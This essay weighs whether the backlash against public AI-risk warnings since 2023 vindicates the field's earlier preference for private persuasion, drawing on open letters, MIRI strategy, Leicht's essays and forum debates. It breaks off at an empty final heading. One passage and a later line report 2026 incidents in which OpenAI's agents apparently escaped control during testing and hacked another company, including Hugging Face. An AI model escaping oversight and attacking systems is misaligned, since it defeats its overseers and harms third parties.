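# Does the Political Backlash Against AI Risk Warnings Vindicate the Early Caution About Publicity?

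## How AI risk moved from private persuasion to public warning

AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. For some twenty years few people took that danger seriously, and most of them worked privately. They wrote for researchers, raised money from sympathetic donors and talked to officials one at a time. In 2023 many of them went public, with open letters, a magazine article and a statement on extinction signed by the heads of three leading AI companies. Hostility followed, and opponents took up "doomer" as a label for anyone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and reject most limits on it, organised against regulation. California's governor vetoed a safety bill in 2024, and in 2025 several governments shifted their emphasis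 from safety to competitiveness. Some who had preferred to work quietly had feared something like this. Whether events proved them right depends on what they feared, what the warnings consisted of, and how much of the hostility would have come anyway.

### The early caution and the fears behind it

The early caution was a preference, common in this small field before 2023, for persuading researchers, donors and officials privately rather than campaigning in public. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit and one of the field's oldest organisations, is a fair example. According to a strategy update by MIRI (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that he had been wrong, and around 2003 the institute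 began working on how to make such AI safe. It spent the next two decades building a community and then a research field, and aimed its outreach at technical people who might do the research themselves.

People gave several reasons for working this way, and the reasons don't stand or fall together.

People who feared that AI risk would become a partisan issue had climate change in mind. In the United States, much of one party came to oppose climate action partly because the other party had made it a cause. Partisan coding, in which people come to see a position as belonging to one camp, is hard to undo, and it is especially damaging for problems whose remedies have to survive changes of government.

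Some also feared losing the experts' goodwill. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) collects the objections she had heard to any attempt to slow the technology. It quotes the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected a push for regulation to fail and to leave AI researchers seeing safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Grace also cites Yudkowsky's worry that spreading fear would alienate the top laboratories. This was the most serious danger for anyone committed to private persuasion, since the researchers were the people they were trying to persuade.

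A third worry was that regulation would be crude. Officials would know little about systems that did not yet exist, and a frightened public might demand remedies that missed the real problem or bound only the more careful companies. Grace answers that slowing a field down takes little understanding, and that poorly informed rules routinely do it by accident. That seems right if the goal is delay, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants well-aimed tests or licences and fears that a clumsy law will use up the political chance to get them.

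Finally, warning the world that a technology could give its owner enormous power also advertises it. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 commentary in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, says that "doomer" writing inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. Some people in the movement think the movement also helped create DeepMind and Anthropic. If these accounts are right, this harm came early, from the quiet period itself. OpenAI was founded in 2015, and the early writing reached technical people and rich donors, the very people able to start a laboratory.

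### Policy or neglect

It would be easy to describe all this as a strategy of silence. Participants' own recollections are more mixed. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a long-time reader of the forum LessWrong asked why nobody had drawn up plans, ten or fifteen years earlier, for explaining the danger to the wider world. ("Alignment" is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.)

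Several of the answers describe things that were missing. The field was tiny until 2022. The economy and health care had far more salience, meaning attention from the public and politicians, whether favourable or not. Nobody was sure which policies to ask for, so a media plan would have become outdated every couple of years. The organiser of a volunteer outreach project added that the subculture had many thinkers and few people who got things done.

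Other answers do describe a choice. One researcher at an industry laboratory had expected the subject to reach the mainstream and the quality of discussion to fall when it did. Seeing no good way to improve the public debate, the researcher chose detailed conversations with individuals and small groups, especially people making important decisions. The same volunteer organiser recalled that the thinkers sometimes actively discouraged others from broad outreach because they had little faith in public discussion. Grace, writing three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, agreed that the subject was under a "quasi-taboo".

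But her taboo covered only proposals to slow AI down, not public discussion of the danger, which a few people had been engaged in for years. Rob Miles had run a YouTube channel on the subject since 2017, and Kelsey Piper had written about it for the news site Vox since 2018. Some people also turned to outreach before ChatGPT came out. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, says in the same thread that he moved much of his time from technical work to outreach during 2022. He expected Google to start seeing language models as a threat to its search engine, and he had noticed well-connected people growing anxious.

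These are the memories of people who chose to answer a forum post, and people can easily come to remember an oversight as a plan. Probably no organisation imposed silence, but some people preferred to work privately, some actively discouraged publicity, and much of the public work was left undone because nobody took it up. People who deliberately kept quiet can claim credit for foresight, whereas quiet that resulted from neglect may at most have been lucky, and it also did some harm. The researcher who had chosen small groups thought the choice had turned out well, but said that if the sudden change had been foreseeable, the community should have had more "huge asks" ready.

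### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on the 30th. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good using evidence and reasoning. Its donors had funded much early work on AI risk. One participant in the LessWrong thread thought the scandal had seriously undermined the most powerful proponents' credibility with insiders, though perhaps not with the public. Any damage to the movement's standing from the scandal came before the first big public warning.

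OpenAI followed with GPT-4, a stronger model, on 14 March 2023. On 29 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, released *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They wanted the pause used to develop shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. They also asked for new regulators, the tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They warned of propaganda and job losses as well as extinction. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that it was not calling for a ban on AI research in general or on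 products already on the market.

Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the first signatories, who also included Emad Mostaque, the head of the AI company Stability AI. The letter now has 31,810 signatures. Within two days, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts had expressed concern about the letter's use of their work, and that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

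Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which TIME published on the day of the letter's release, he called a six-month pause better than none but said that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wanted the big computing clusters closed, a falling ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and a register of every specialised chip sold. He wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. One of his reasons for writing was that friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the danger, tended to reply that perhaps nobody should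 build such a thing.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures. The scientists included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning. Bengio had also signed the pause letter, as DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. The statement asked governments for no specific policy, which must have made it easier for company heads to sign. Across these three texts, weaker demands came with more institutionally powerful signatories, and Yudkowsky, who asked for the most, had no co-signers.

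Politicians were listening by then. MIRI's chief executive recalls that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a forum that year by asking attendees for their "p(doom)", their estimated probability of an AI doomsday. On 1 and 2 November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could do serious and even catastrophic harm. They promised to cooperate on identifying the risks but did not commit to a pause. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute the same week.

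MIRI's change of method lasted. The stated objective of its communications strategy the following year was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier models, those at or near the most capable of their time (MIRI, 2024).

### Two sources of attention

ChatGPT and the warnings both drew attention to AI, so judging the early caution requires separating their effects. Without the pause letter, the TIME article or the extinction statement, ChatGPT would still have reached the public. Rival companies would still have hurried out similar products, as Reuters describes them doing, and firms with that much money at stake would presumably still have lobbied against rules that cost them. Any backlash that would have happened anyway is not evidence against publicity. The actual events of 2023 should therefore be compared with a 2023 that had ChatGPT but not the warnings. Comparing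 them with the calm of 2021 would attribute ChatGPT's effects to the warnings.

MIRI's chief executive writes that the release of ChatGPT seems to have shifted what many groups were willing to discuss. He also calls the public statements by Hinton and Bengio pivotal, lists the extinction statement alongside them, and reports that Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week. MIRI has an interest in this account, which credits its own publicity as one of the causes.

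AI products could also frighten people without help from campaigners. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum essay, cites the early behaviour of Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, and argues that reckless releases scare the public and so open the debate. If so, companies drew some of the public's attention to AI risk in particular, and not only to AI in general, by releasing software that behaved strangely.

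The warnings and the product releases were not independent. The pause letter used GPT-4 as its threshold, and Hendrycks says he held back a finished paper for a lay audience for months so that it would come out after GPT-4. People listened to the warnings because the product had already drawn their attention to AI, so there may be no clean way to divide that attention between the two. It is more useful to ask what the opposition targeted. If companies and politicians fought rules on copyright or privacy as hard as rules on catastrophe, money is a better explanation than the warnings. If their hostility centered on extinction framing (presenting AI chiefly as a threat to human survival), or on specific passages such as the one on airstrikes, the warnings are more to blame.

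### Four conditions for vindication

A backlash after a warning does not by itself show that the warning was a mistake. Four things have to be true for the early caution to be vindicated.

1. **The cost was real and lasting.** An unpleasant label or a bad year in Washington is a cost, but a passing one. The fear was of durable damage, such as a party that opposes safety rules as a matter of identity, or researchers who stop listening.
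2. **The warnings caused it.** They need not be the only cause, but the damage has to be clearly greater than it would have been with ChatGPT alone.
3. **The cost outweighed the gains.** Someone can predict a backlash correctly and still give bad advice, if speaking up won more than it lost. The test of causation has to be the same on both sides. Anyone who blames ChatGPT for the hostility while crediting the letters for the summit is keeping two sets of books, and so is anyone who does the reverse.
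4. **A quieter course was available.** There must have been something else to do in 2023 that would have avoided the damage and still achieved something. Inside MIRI, Lisa Thiergart recorded her dissent from the new strategy at the time. She preferred technical arguments, ideally with experiments behind them, aimed at government advisers, regulators and decision makers in the laboratories. The Transformer commentary has a different complaint, that the movement sounded the alarm before it had built a broad coalition. That is an argument for better preparation, and it gives little comfort to those who advised keeping quiet.

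If any one of these fails, the early caution is not vindicated, at least for the fear in question. Some of the four fears could be correct and others not, so a person might have been right about party politics and wrong about regulation.

The advice against publicity could also have been right in 2014 and wrong by 2023. In 2014, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wider readership, a mass campaign would have had no product to point to, no agreed demand to make and little public interest to build on. It could easily have led researchers to dismiss what was then a tiny field. By the spring of 2023, millions of people were using the technology and reporters were asking about it, so the people worried about AI could no longer keep it out of politics by staying silent. The caution may also have done its harm earlier, in the years when nobody wrote the plans and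 demands that the field lacked in 2023.

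## The case that the backlash proves the early caution right

Few writers make the full case that events have proved the early caution right. Most hold only one part of it, such as a fear that experts will lose credibility or a distrust of mass movements. This section combines those parts into the strongest argument their holders would accept.

1. Before 2023 AI risk belonged to no party. Officials knew how little they knew about AI, and they treated the safety experts who briefed them as neutral.
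2. Private persuasion of those officials was working and could have gone on working.
3. The public warnings, above all the extinction framing and the calls for a pause, gave opponents a target and a reason to organise.
4. The opposition that followed cost the cause laws, government support and its experts' reputation for neutrality.
5. These losses will last. A subject that has become one party's cause seldom stops being one, and people who have heard a false alarm listen less to the next.
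6. Publicity won little that private persuasion would not have won anyway.
7. So the people who advised against publicity were right.

The conclusion needs all six premises. The writers who come closest to holding it support some premises much more strongly than others, and some of those writers would reject the conclusion.

### The climate precedent

*AI scares and changing public beliefs* raised the fear that AI risk would become a partisan issue in early 2023, before the backlash had taken shape. It cites a 2013 study of American opinion on global warming by the political scientist Deborah Guber. As the evidence and the experts converged on humans as the cause, half the public grew markedly more sceptical of that explanation. The essay, whose writer had done academic research on cognitive bias, attributes this to social reward. People gain by sharing the important beliefs of those around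 them, so they look harder for reasons to agree with their own side and find the other side's arguments unpleasant to think about. If that is right, better evidence won't reverse the partisan divide once it has formed.

The writer thought there was still time for AI because public beliefs about the danger were weak and did not follow existing loyalties, and safety researchers had not yet made enemies of machine-learning researchers. The essay's advice was mostly about how to speak about the danger. A speaker who announces near-certain doom may lead the audience to decide he is crazy before he has explained his assumptions.

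Some opponents now make the climate comparison themselves. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, a 2026 piece in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, calls AI doomerism "the climate template". It cites Bill McKibben, the climate campaigner, who signed the 2023 extinction statement and said he did so because early climate warnings had gone unheeded. One newsletter can't show how many voters now link AI risk with climate politics, and polls would be needed to measure that. The piece opens with Senator Bernie Sanders, his forecast of mass job losses and his bill to halt new data centres, and brings in the extinction statement later as supporting evidence. Sanders's complaints about corporations and jobs did not depend on that statement.

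### "Too successful too soon"

In June 2023, within weeks of the extinction statement, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, wrote that efforts to raise awareness might have been "too successful too soon". He thought that AI able to threaten humanity was probably more than ten years away, perhaps more than twenty or thirty, though he could not rule out something sooner. The press was conveying much more urgency.

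He asked his readers to imagine 2028 in a world of long timelines. The extinction that experts had warned of, and that politicians had staked their reputations on, has not happened. AI has brought large benefits, along with the bias, misinformation and job losses that AI ethics researchers had stressed all along. The alarm of 2023 looks silly, as *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on resource exhaustion, came to look to many people. But the period of greatest danger is only beginning, and the leaders whose support is now essential remember being embarrassed. He suggested that advocates say plainly that the date was unknown, stay on good terms with the ethics researchers, who might well look right in five years, and plan for the politicians' embarrassment. He also doubted that most AI researchers agreed with the statement, and expected them to push back.

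One reader replied that even if transformative AI were twenty or thirty years off, AI in 2033 would still be doing impressive things and people would see more coming, so hardly anybody would think the warners of 2023 had cried wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this plausible to likely, and a strong counter-argument. Another reader thought it overwhelmingly likely. A third disagreed, arguing that impressive systems that did people good would seem harmless, the public would see no sign of the predicted catastrophe, and opponents would say that doomers had slowed down something wonderful. Another reply cited movements that had warned for decades without losing their audience, including those against nuclear war and global warming. The climate example is only partly reassuring, because those warnings kept their force largely with one side of politics.

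The LessWrong discussion *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* includes a way to quantify the problem. Suppose that losing the flock is a hundred times as bad for the shepherd as raising the alarm, but only ten times as bad for his neighbours as having to come running. The shepherd should shout whenever he puts the chance of a wolf above 1 in 100, but the neighbours want to hear from him only when it is above 1 in 10. Between those thresholds, he has good reason to warn them even though they would rather he didn't. At a 5% chance, nineteen warnings in twenty will be false, so an audience can lose patience with someone who has made no mistake.

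Events have not gone as predicted. The closest match came in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 fell short of expectations. That December, Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reported that people worried about AI risk feared Washington was overreacting to a short-term disappointment. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said the doomers' story was wrong. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who shares their worries, replied that the case "isn't about imminence".

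The mood lasted less than a year. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped its control during testing and hacked another company, and other developers reported similar incidents. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, who judged the main incident more than halfway to a full AI takeover. When a junior researcher, Jacob Coxon, then resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, his posts set off a public debate. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, a sceptical article, calls this odd because the claims were not new. If earlier warnings had made the public tired of the subject, repeating them should have drawn little attention.

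Ó hÉigeartaigh's mechanism needs a long quiet period between the alarm and the danger, and the three years after his post were not quiet. This weakens the mechanism but doesn't disprove it, because nobody knows how close the danger is. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report, released on 5 November, which found that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI itself. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and sceptics of an "intelligence explosion" were unconvinced. The same article quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, on a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Warnings like his could still come to be seen as crying wolf because they give a date for catastrophe. That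 charge would apply less to the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023, which gave none.

Exhaustion with failed predictions about AI also can't explain California's veto in 2024 or the governments' change of emphasis in early 2025, because both came before the disappointment over GPT-5. Opponents can cite failed predictions about other dangers, as Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) does by placing AI in a line of unfulfilled prophecies about nuclear war, pollution and overpopulation. But they could have made that argument however carefully anyone had spoken about AI.

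### From neutral expert to partisan

Anton Leicht's February 2025 essay *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* gives the fullest account of what was lost. Leicht, now a fellow at the Carnegie think tank, argues that the successes of 2023 came from reaching politicians early. His main example is Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, whose repeated meetings with safety advocates led to the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute. Politicians wanted someone to explain AI to them, few people could do it well, and those who could were able to add a message about risk. Advocates could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about big technology companies.

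By 2025, he writes, that had ended. Politicians knew more about AI, though less than they thought. Safety was seen as part of Biden-era regulation, and an aide could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on California's SB 1047. He thought safety had ended up in the worst position available, associated with Democrats closely enough to provoke Republican retaliation but not closely enough for Democrats to campaign on it. It had also become too politically risky for what commentators call "Secret Congress", the quiet bipartisan lawmaking on subjects the public isn't watching.

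This strongly supports the claims that private persuasion once worked and that something real has been lost, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. Politicians would have learned about AI after ChatGPT whatever the safety advocates did. On Leicht's account, a bill and an administration's rules marked experts as partisan, and these are what private persuasion of officials is meant to produce. An adviser who had quietly talked the Biden White House into the same rules, and never signed a letter, would have had much the same trouble with its successor. Leicht also traces part of the movement's weakness to the early caution itself. In polls, the public supports safety rules but does not rank AI safety among its priorities. He attributes this partly to an early decision, inherited from effective altruism, to be a movement of elites with little to say to ordinary people.

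### The argument against a mass movement

Seven months later, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and advocates were talking about building a popular movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht urged funders to have nothing to do with it.

He starts from the claim that people commit to a movement for a broad idea and some definite demands, and judge it by whether it is winning those demands. Useful safety policy keeps changing with the technology. It depends on whether developers gain more from training a model or from the computing they use to run it, and on how good Chinese models are. By 2025, a movement founded on a pause at GPT-4's level, or on rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, would have been asking for something unworkable. Specialists can drop a demand quickly, but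 people who joined because of it feel betrayed. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union did well with one fixed demand, and its supporters did not move on to another cause together afterwards.

Some movements cope with changing demands because they can see whether they are succeeding. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because anyone could count the deaths. AI risk campaigners can't observe whether the probability of extinction is falling. Leicht argues that some apparent victories may even do harm, as when companies stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. Without a common measure, leaders can't easily justify a change of course to their followers.

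Other causes can take over a movement in that condition. The technical arguments about loss of control won't draw large crowds, so organisers will appeal to people's anger about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies. Those causes have simpler demands and more supporters. Politicians then learn that the public wants "AI regulation" and respond with rules that do little to prevent catastrophe.

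He thinks failure would also damage what the field already had. In the summer of 2025, ninety-nine senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws because, he says, they believed the opposition was genuine. Had safety donors spent the previous year building groups on the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have traced the funding and dismissed all the opposition as manufactured. Officials in the Trump administration were already tracking which funders were behind which advice. That suspicion would fall even on people who had never heard of the funders.

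Experts would also suffer by association. The public knows little about the subject, so the most visible protest would define it for them. Research on environmental campaigns suggests that radicals can help moderates if people see the two as clearly separate. Leicht doubts that anyone would see them that way here, because the same donors fund both.

This is a persuasive argument against one kind of publicity, and the part about capture has since found some support. Leicht's example in his April 2026 essay *Seductive Salience* is the bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he considers incoherent. Safety advocates had reached the two politicians early and brought some talk of extinction risk into their language. Leicht restates the early caution, arguing that once a subject has high salience, its fate depends more on the economy and the public mood than on the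 merits of any policy, so rules that need precision should stay out of the limelight.

It still doesn't establish the conclusion about 2023. The warnings that year came mostly from scientists and company heads, and the movement Leicht feared barely existed two years later. He concedes that the Sanders wing would have turned against AI anyway, because doing so fits its case against corporations, and that the advocates' contribution is hard to measure. He also puts some of the blame on companies, since advocates have good reason to go to the public if companies refuse every compromise. On frontier safety, he wants companies and advocates to settle the rules between themselves, political money to be spent on keeping politicians from raising the subject, and international cooperation to be worked out in meetings far from public attention. But he doesn't reject all public campaigning. In the 2025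 essay, he recommended narrow groups with real constituencies, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

### Warnings as advertisements

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) makes a different complaint, that telling people superintelligence is possible and immensely powerful makes them want to build it. Many people have claimed that early writing on AI risk inspired the leading laboratories, and he gives specific examples. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to the institute that became MIRI and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor in that circle, was also an early investor in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI within months. In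 2017 Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's main funder, directed $30 million to OpenAI. Until 2022 the movement's leaders welcomed recruiters from the laboratories at its conferences.

Hardly any of this was public campaigning. It happened through donors, invitations and conversations among people who already knew one another, as early advocates of caution had recommended. Landau-Taylor expects the same result from lobbying. If advocates convince the American government that AI is the key to the future and too dangerous to leave to companies, he says, it will pay for military research, as it has with other powerful technologies. A private briefing at the Pentagon would carry at least as much of that risk as a public march. So his argument supports the fear that warnings advertise the technology, but it is also an argument against privately persuading founders and officials.

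His evidence that the contacts happened is stronger than his evidence of what they changed. DeepMind might have found other investors, and machine learning was improving for reasons unrelated to Yudkowsky. He also sees no reason to expect superintelligence soon, and thinks delay is worthless while American institutions are in decline. LessWrong readers discussing *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* disagreed about how much more time would help. One doubted that the past decade's research amounted to a tenth of what safe AI would need, while another thought a hundred years at that pace might be enough.

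Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims made for language models, made a version of this argument about publicity in early March 2026. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* argues that loud predictions of imminent human-level AI gave the companies free advertising and helped persuade the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. Marcus thinks this explains, "perhaps in part", why Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, turned on Anthropic when it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in control. That hedge fits the evidence. His complaint also assumes that the warners oversold the technology, which became harder to maintain after that summer's hacking incidents.

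### Foresight and hindsight

Very little of this case was written down before the events it explains. In 2022, Byrnes expected that a push for regulation would fail and lose researchers' goodwill. The climate comparison and Ó hÉigeartaigh's post date from the first half of 2023, after the subject had become public but before the veto and before governments changed course. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked MIRI's head at the time, among others, whether raising awareness might speed AI up, and that they thought it entirely plausible. That would be the earliest forecast, but he didn't publish the recollection until January 2025. He also says he had pictured a race against foreign governments, whereas the race that happened was between American companies for profit.

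Leicht wrote his account of the loss of the neutral expert just after the Paris summit of February 2025, so it is hindsight. His essay against a movement makes predictions about the years after 2025, so the earlier backlash can't confirm them. Marcus was also explaining events that had already happened.

That leaves the two warnings of 2023 as the best evidence that anyone foresaw the politics, and neither recommended keeping quiet. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the push for wide awareness had not been wrong and might prove necessary. The climate essay called for more safety researchers to learn how to talk to the public.

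## Three arguments against that conclusion

Most people who reject that conclusion agree that the opposition is real and has done the cause some harm, but they explain it differently. Some say companies would have fought any serious rule, whatever anyone had said about extinction. Others say the warnings were right and should have come sooner and in plainer words. A third group thinks it was right to go public, but with a different message and different allies. Accepting one of these arguments can mean giving up another, so a critic may not be able to use all three.

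### Companies would have fought any serious rule

The cryptocurrency industry built an effective political fund, Fairshake, even though nobody had warned that cryptocurrency would end humanity. The Argument, an American magazine, describes the AI industry's fund, Leading the Future, as an attempt to repeat that success against candidates who want to regulate AI.

The reception of different policies also suggests that the warnings themselves did not provoke the backlash. Leicht's *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) compares the binding rules that advocates sought after ChatGPT with the AI safety institutes that governments founded in the same period. Binding rules drew organised opposition from the companies that would have to obey them, while the institutes met much less. Yet Britain's institute grew directly out of the alarm of 2023, so it should have been an early target if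 the warnings had provoked people.

The politicians' objections were also ordinary ones that could be made about any young industry. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would protect established companies from newcomers. Nate Soares quotes both remarks in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025).

This argument is weaker if copyright or privacy rules of similar cost met little resistance. It is also weaker if the money and the organisations appeared after the warnings of spring 2023 but before anyone had proposed a binding rule, or if politicians with no industry donors turned hostile and gave the talk of doom as their reason.

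California's SB 1047 offers a further test. Leicht reports that the bill's vocal critics, including companies smaller than the market leaders and academics who favour open-source software, largely kept up their opposition after its supporters made substantial concessions. If cost alone had driven the critics, they should have softened as the cost fell. They may have feared the precedent, since a cheap first law can lead to expensive later ones. That explanation would save the argument but make it harder to test, because almost any opposition could then count as opposition to cost.

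The best objection to this argument is that money explains why companies oppose rules but not why they win. They often lose, as when the European Union passed its AI Act, which Leicht says remains unpopular in the member states that matter most to AI. So the warnings could have made the lobbying more effective without starting it, for example by letting lobbyists describe a modest reporting law as the work of people who think the world is ending. The argument is meant to refute the second condition, that the warnings caused the damage, but it shows at most that they didn't create the opposition, and leaves open whether they strengthened it.

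### The warnings were right and came too late

MIRI's communications manager had often heard the standard advice to be diplomatic in politics, propose only what officials already find thinkable, and avoid wasting credibility on sounding weird. MIRI rejected that advice in its 2024 communications strategy for three reasons. Many organisations were already being pragmatic, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI while saying something milder in public. Audiences are tired of political talk and notice when someone is managing them. Most importantly, MIRI wanted measures so drastic that only the full message could motivate anyone to take them. It accepted that some people might stop inviting it for a while.

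MIRI aimed the strategy mainly at officials and their staff, then at their advisers, then at the public. It did not expect to win over a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think it needed to. It left protests and grassroots work to others.

Soares made the fuller case for candour in June 2025. He thinks people who believe AI may kill everyone should say so "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. He argues that listeners notice embarrassment, so a speaker who treats the belief as shameful teaches them to do the same. He describes urging the other guests at a dinner to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that the process could start in as little as three years.

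His main evidence was the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People with a slight connection to the pair, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, mostly responded well. Soares also reports that cold emails to celebrities got few answers, and that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would endorse it in public.

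This is decent evidence that blunt talk doesn't make people stop listening, but it is weaker evidence for publicity. Seven people is a small group, praising a book doesn't commit anyone to supporting a law, and the officials whose votes matter stayed quiet. Much of what encouraged Soares happened in private meetings in Washington. An advocate of the early caution could accept nearly everything he says about candour and still decline to publish a book, because a person can be blunt in a private briefing.

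Soares thinks the drafters of SB 1047 were too timid. Some of them are his friends, and he had advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for regulation with real force. One of them took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares concluded that politicians had seen an ordinary industry facing ordinary red tape, because people who truly expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He concedes that the veto fits both views and so doesn't settle the disagreement. When the endorsements came in, the friend said they were "slightly breaking" their picture of what Washington would accept, but added that courage working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023.

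That caveat is the best objection to the argument for candour. AI improved enormously between those years, so a message that sounded mad in the earlier one could have sounded reasonable in the later one. MIRI's critics on LessWrong add that its predictions are hard to falsify and that Yudkowsky has a poor record on the course of AI progress. If they are right, the speaker may not have the credibility that blunt warnings require.

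The book had mixed results. Soares had hoped for "a real chance" that politicians, journalists and neighbours would be taking extinction seriously by the end of 2025. According to the article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a New York Times reviewer compared the book to a Scientology manual, while The Guardian made it book of the day. In 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced an interview with Soares by saying that everyone else had moved on. That is an interviewer's impression, but it would be a surprising one if the book had been a breakthrough. The hacking incidents that summer probably did more than the book to bring the subject back.

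The complaint about lateness goes back further than the book. MIRI admitted that officials and the public were more receptive in 2023 than it had expected, so some of the earlier reluctance rested on a wrong guess about how ordinary people would react. Under *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, someone who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute recalls a missed chance from about 2019. People there could see growing hostility between researchers on AI ethics and researchers on AI safety, and this person guessed that the quarrel might get much worse once AI worries went mainstream. The proposed remedies, such as attending each other's conferences and writing papers in the other side's vocabulary, would have taken little effort, but nobody had time for them. A project on how to talk publicly about AI risks was abandoned for the same reason. The institute had dozens of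 topics like these and only about a fifth of one junior person's time to work on them.

The quiet years left the field unready, but an earlier campaign might not have worked either. Another participant in the thread recalled that in the early 2000s people expected a lone genius to build AI in a basement. A public plan from those years would have prepared for the wrong scenario. A third rejected the premise and argued that the credible signatories and sympathetic newspaper articles of 2023 came from twenty years of groundwork. Some in the field have since tried to prepare better. *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy*, a memo from early 2026, urges people to write detailed plans before the next crisis. Its author has heard that such planning helped some of them respond when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

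The strongest part of this reply concerns money and votes. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, written by a founder, says that "Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones." According to The Argument, Fairshake's method worked because few voters were paying attention to cryptocurrency. When nobody is watching, a politician who sides with a donor loses no votes, so an issue with no constituency tends to lose whenever someone spends money against it. Private persuasion takes place under the same conditions. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* notes that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did. Advocates of quiet work were unopposed in private meetings only while no company cared what was said there.

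The weak point is that the voters may not turn up. Leicht saw in the polls that AI was a low priority for them, and it still was in 2026, when *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argued that people who follow AI overestimate how much voters care about it. According to The Argument, however, Americans are beginning to care intensely, and Leading the Future's first year was a failure. If that is right, money is already losing some of its advantage.

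Soares rejects the third condition because he thinks candour does more good than harm. The argument about money contradicts the fourth, since it implies that a quieter approach in 2023 would only have delayed the fight until companies had a reason to join it.

### Going public was right but the campaign was wrong

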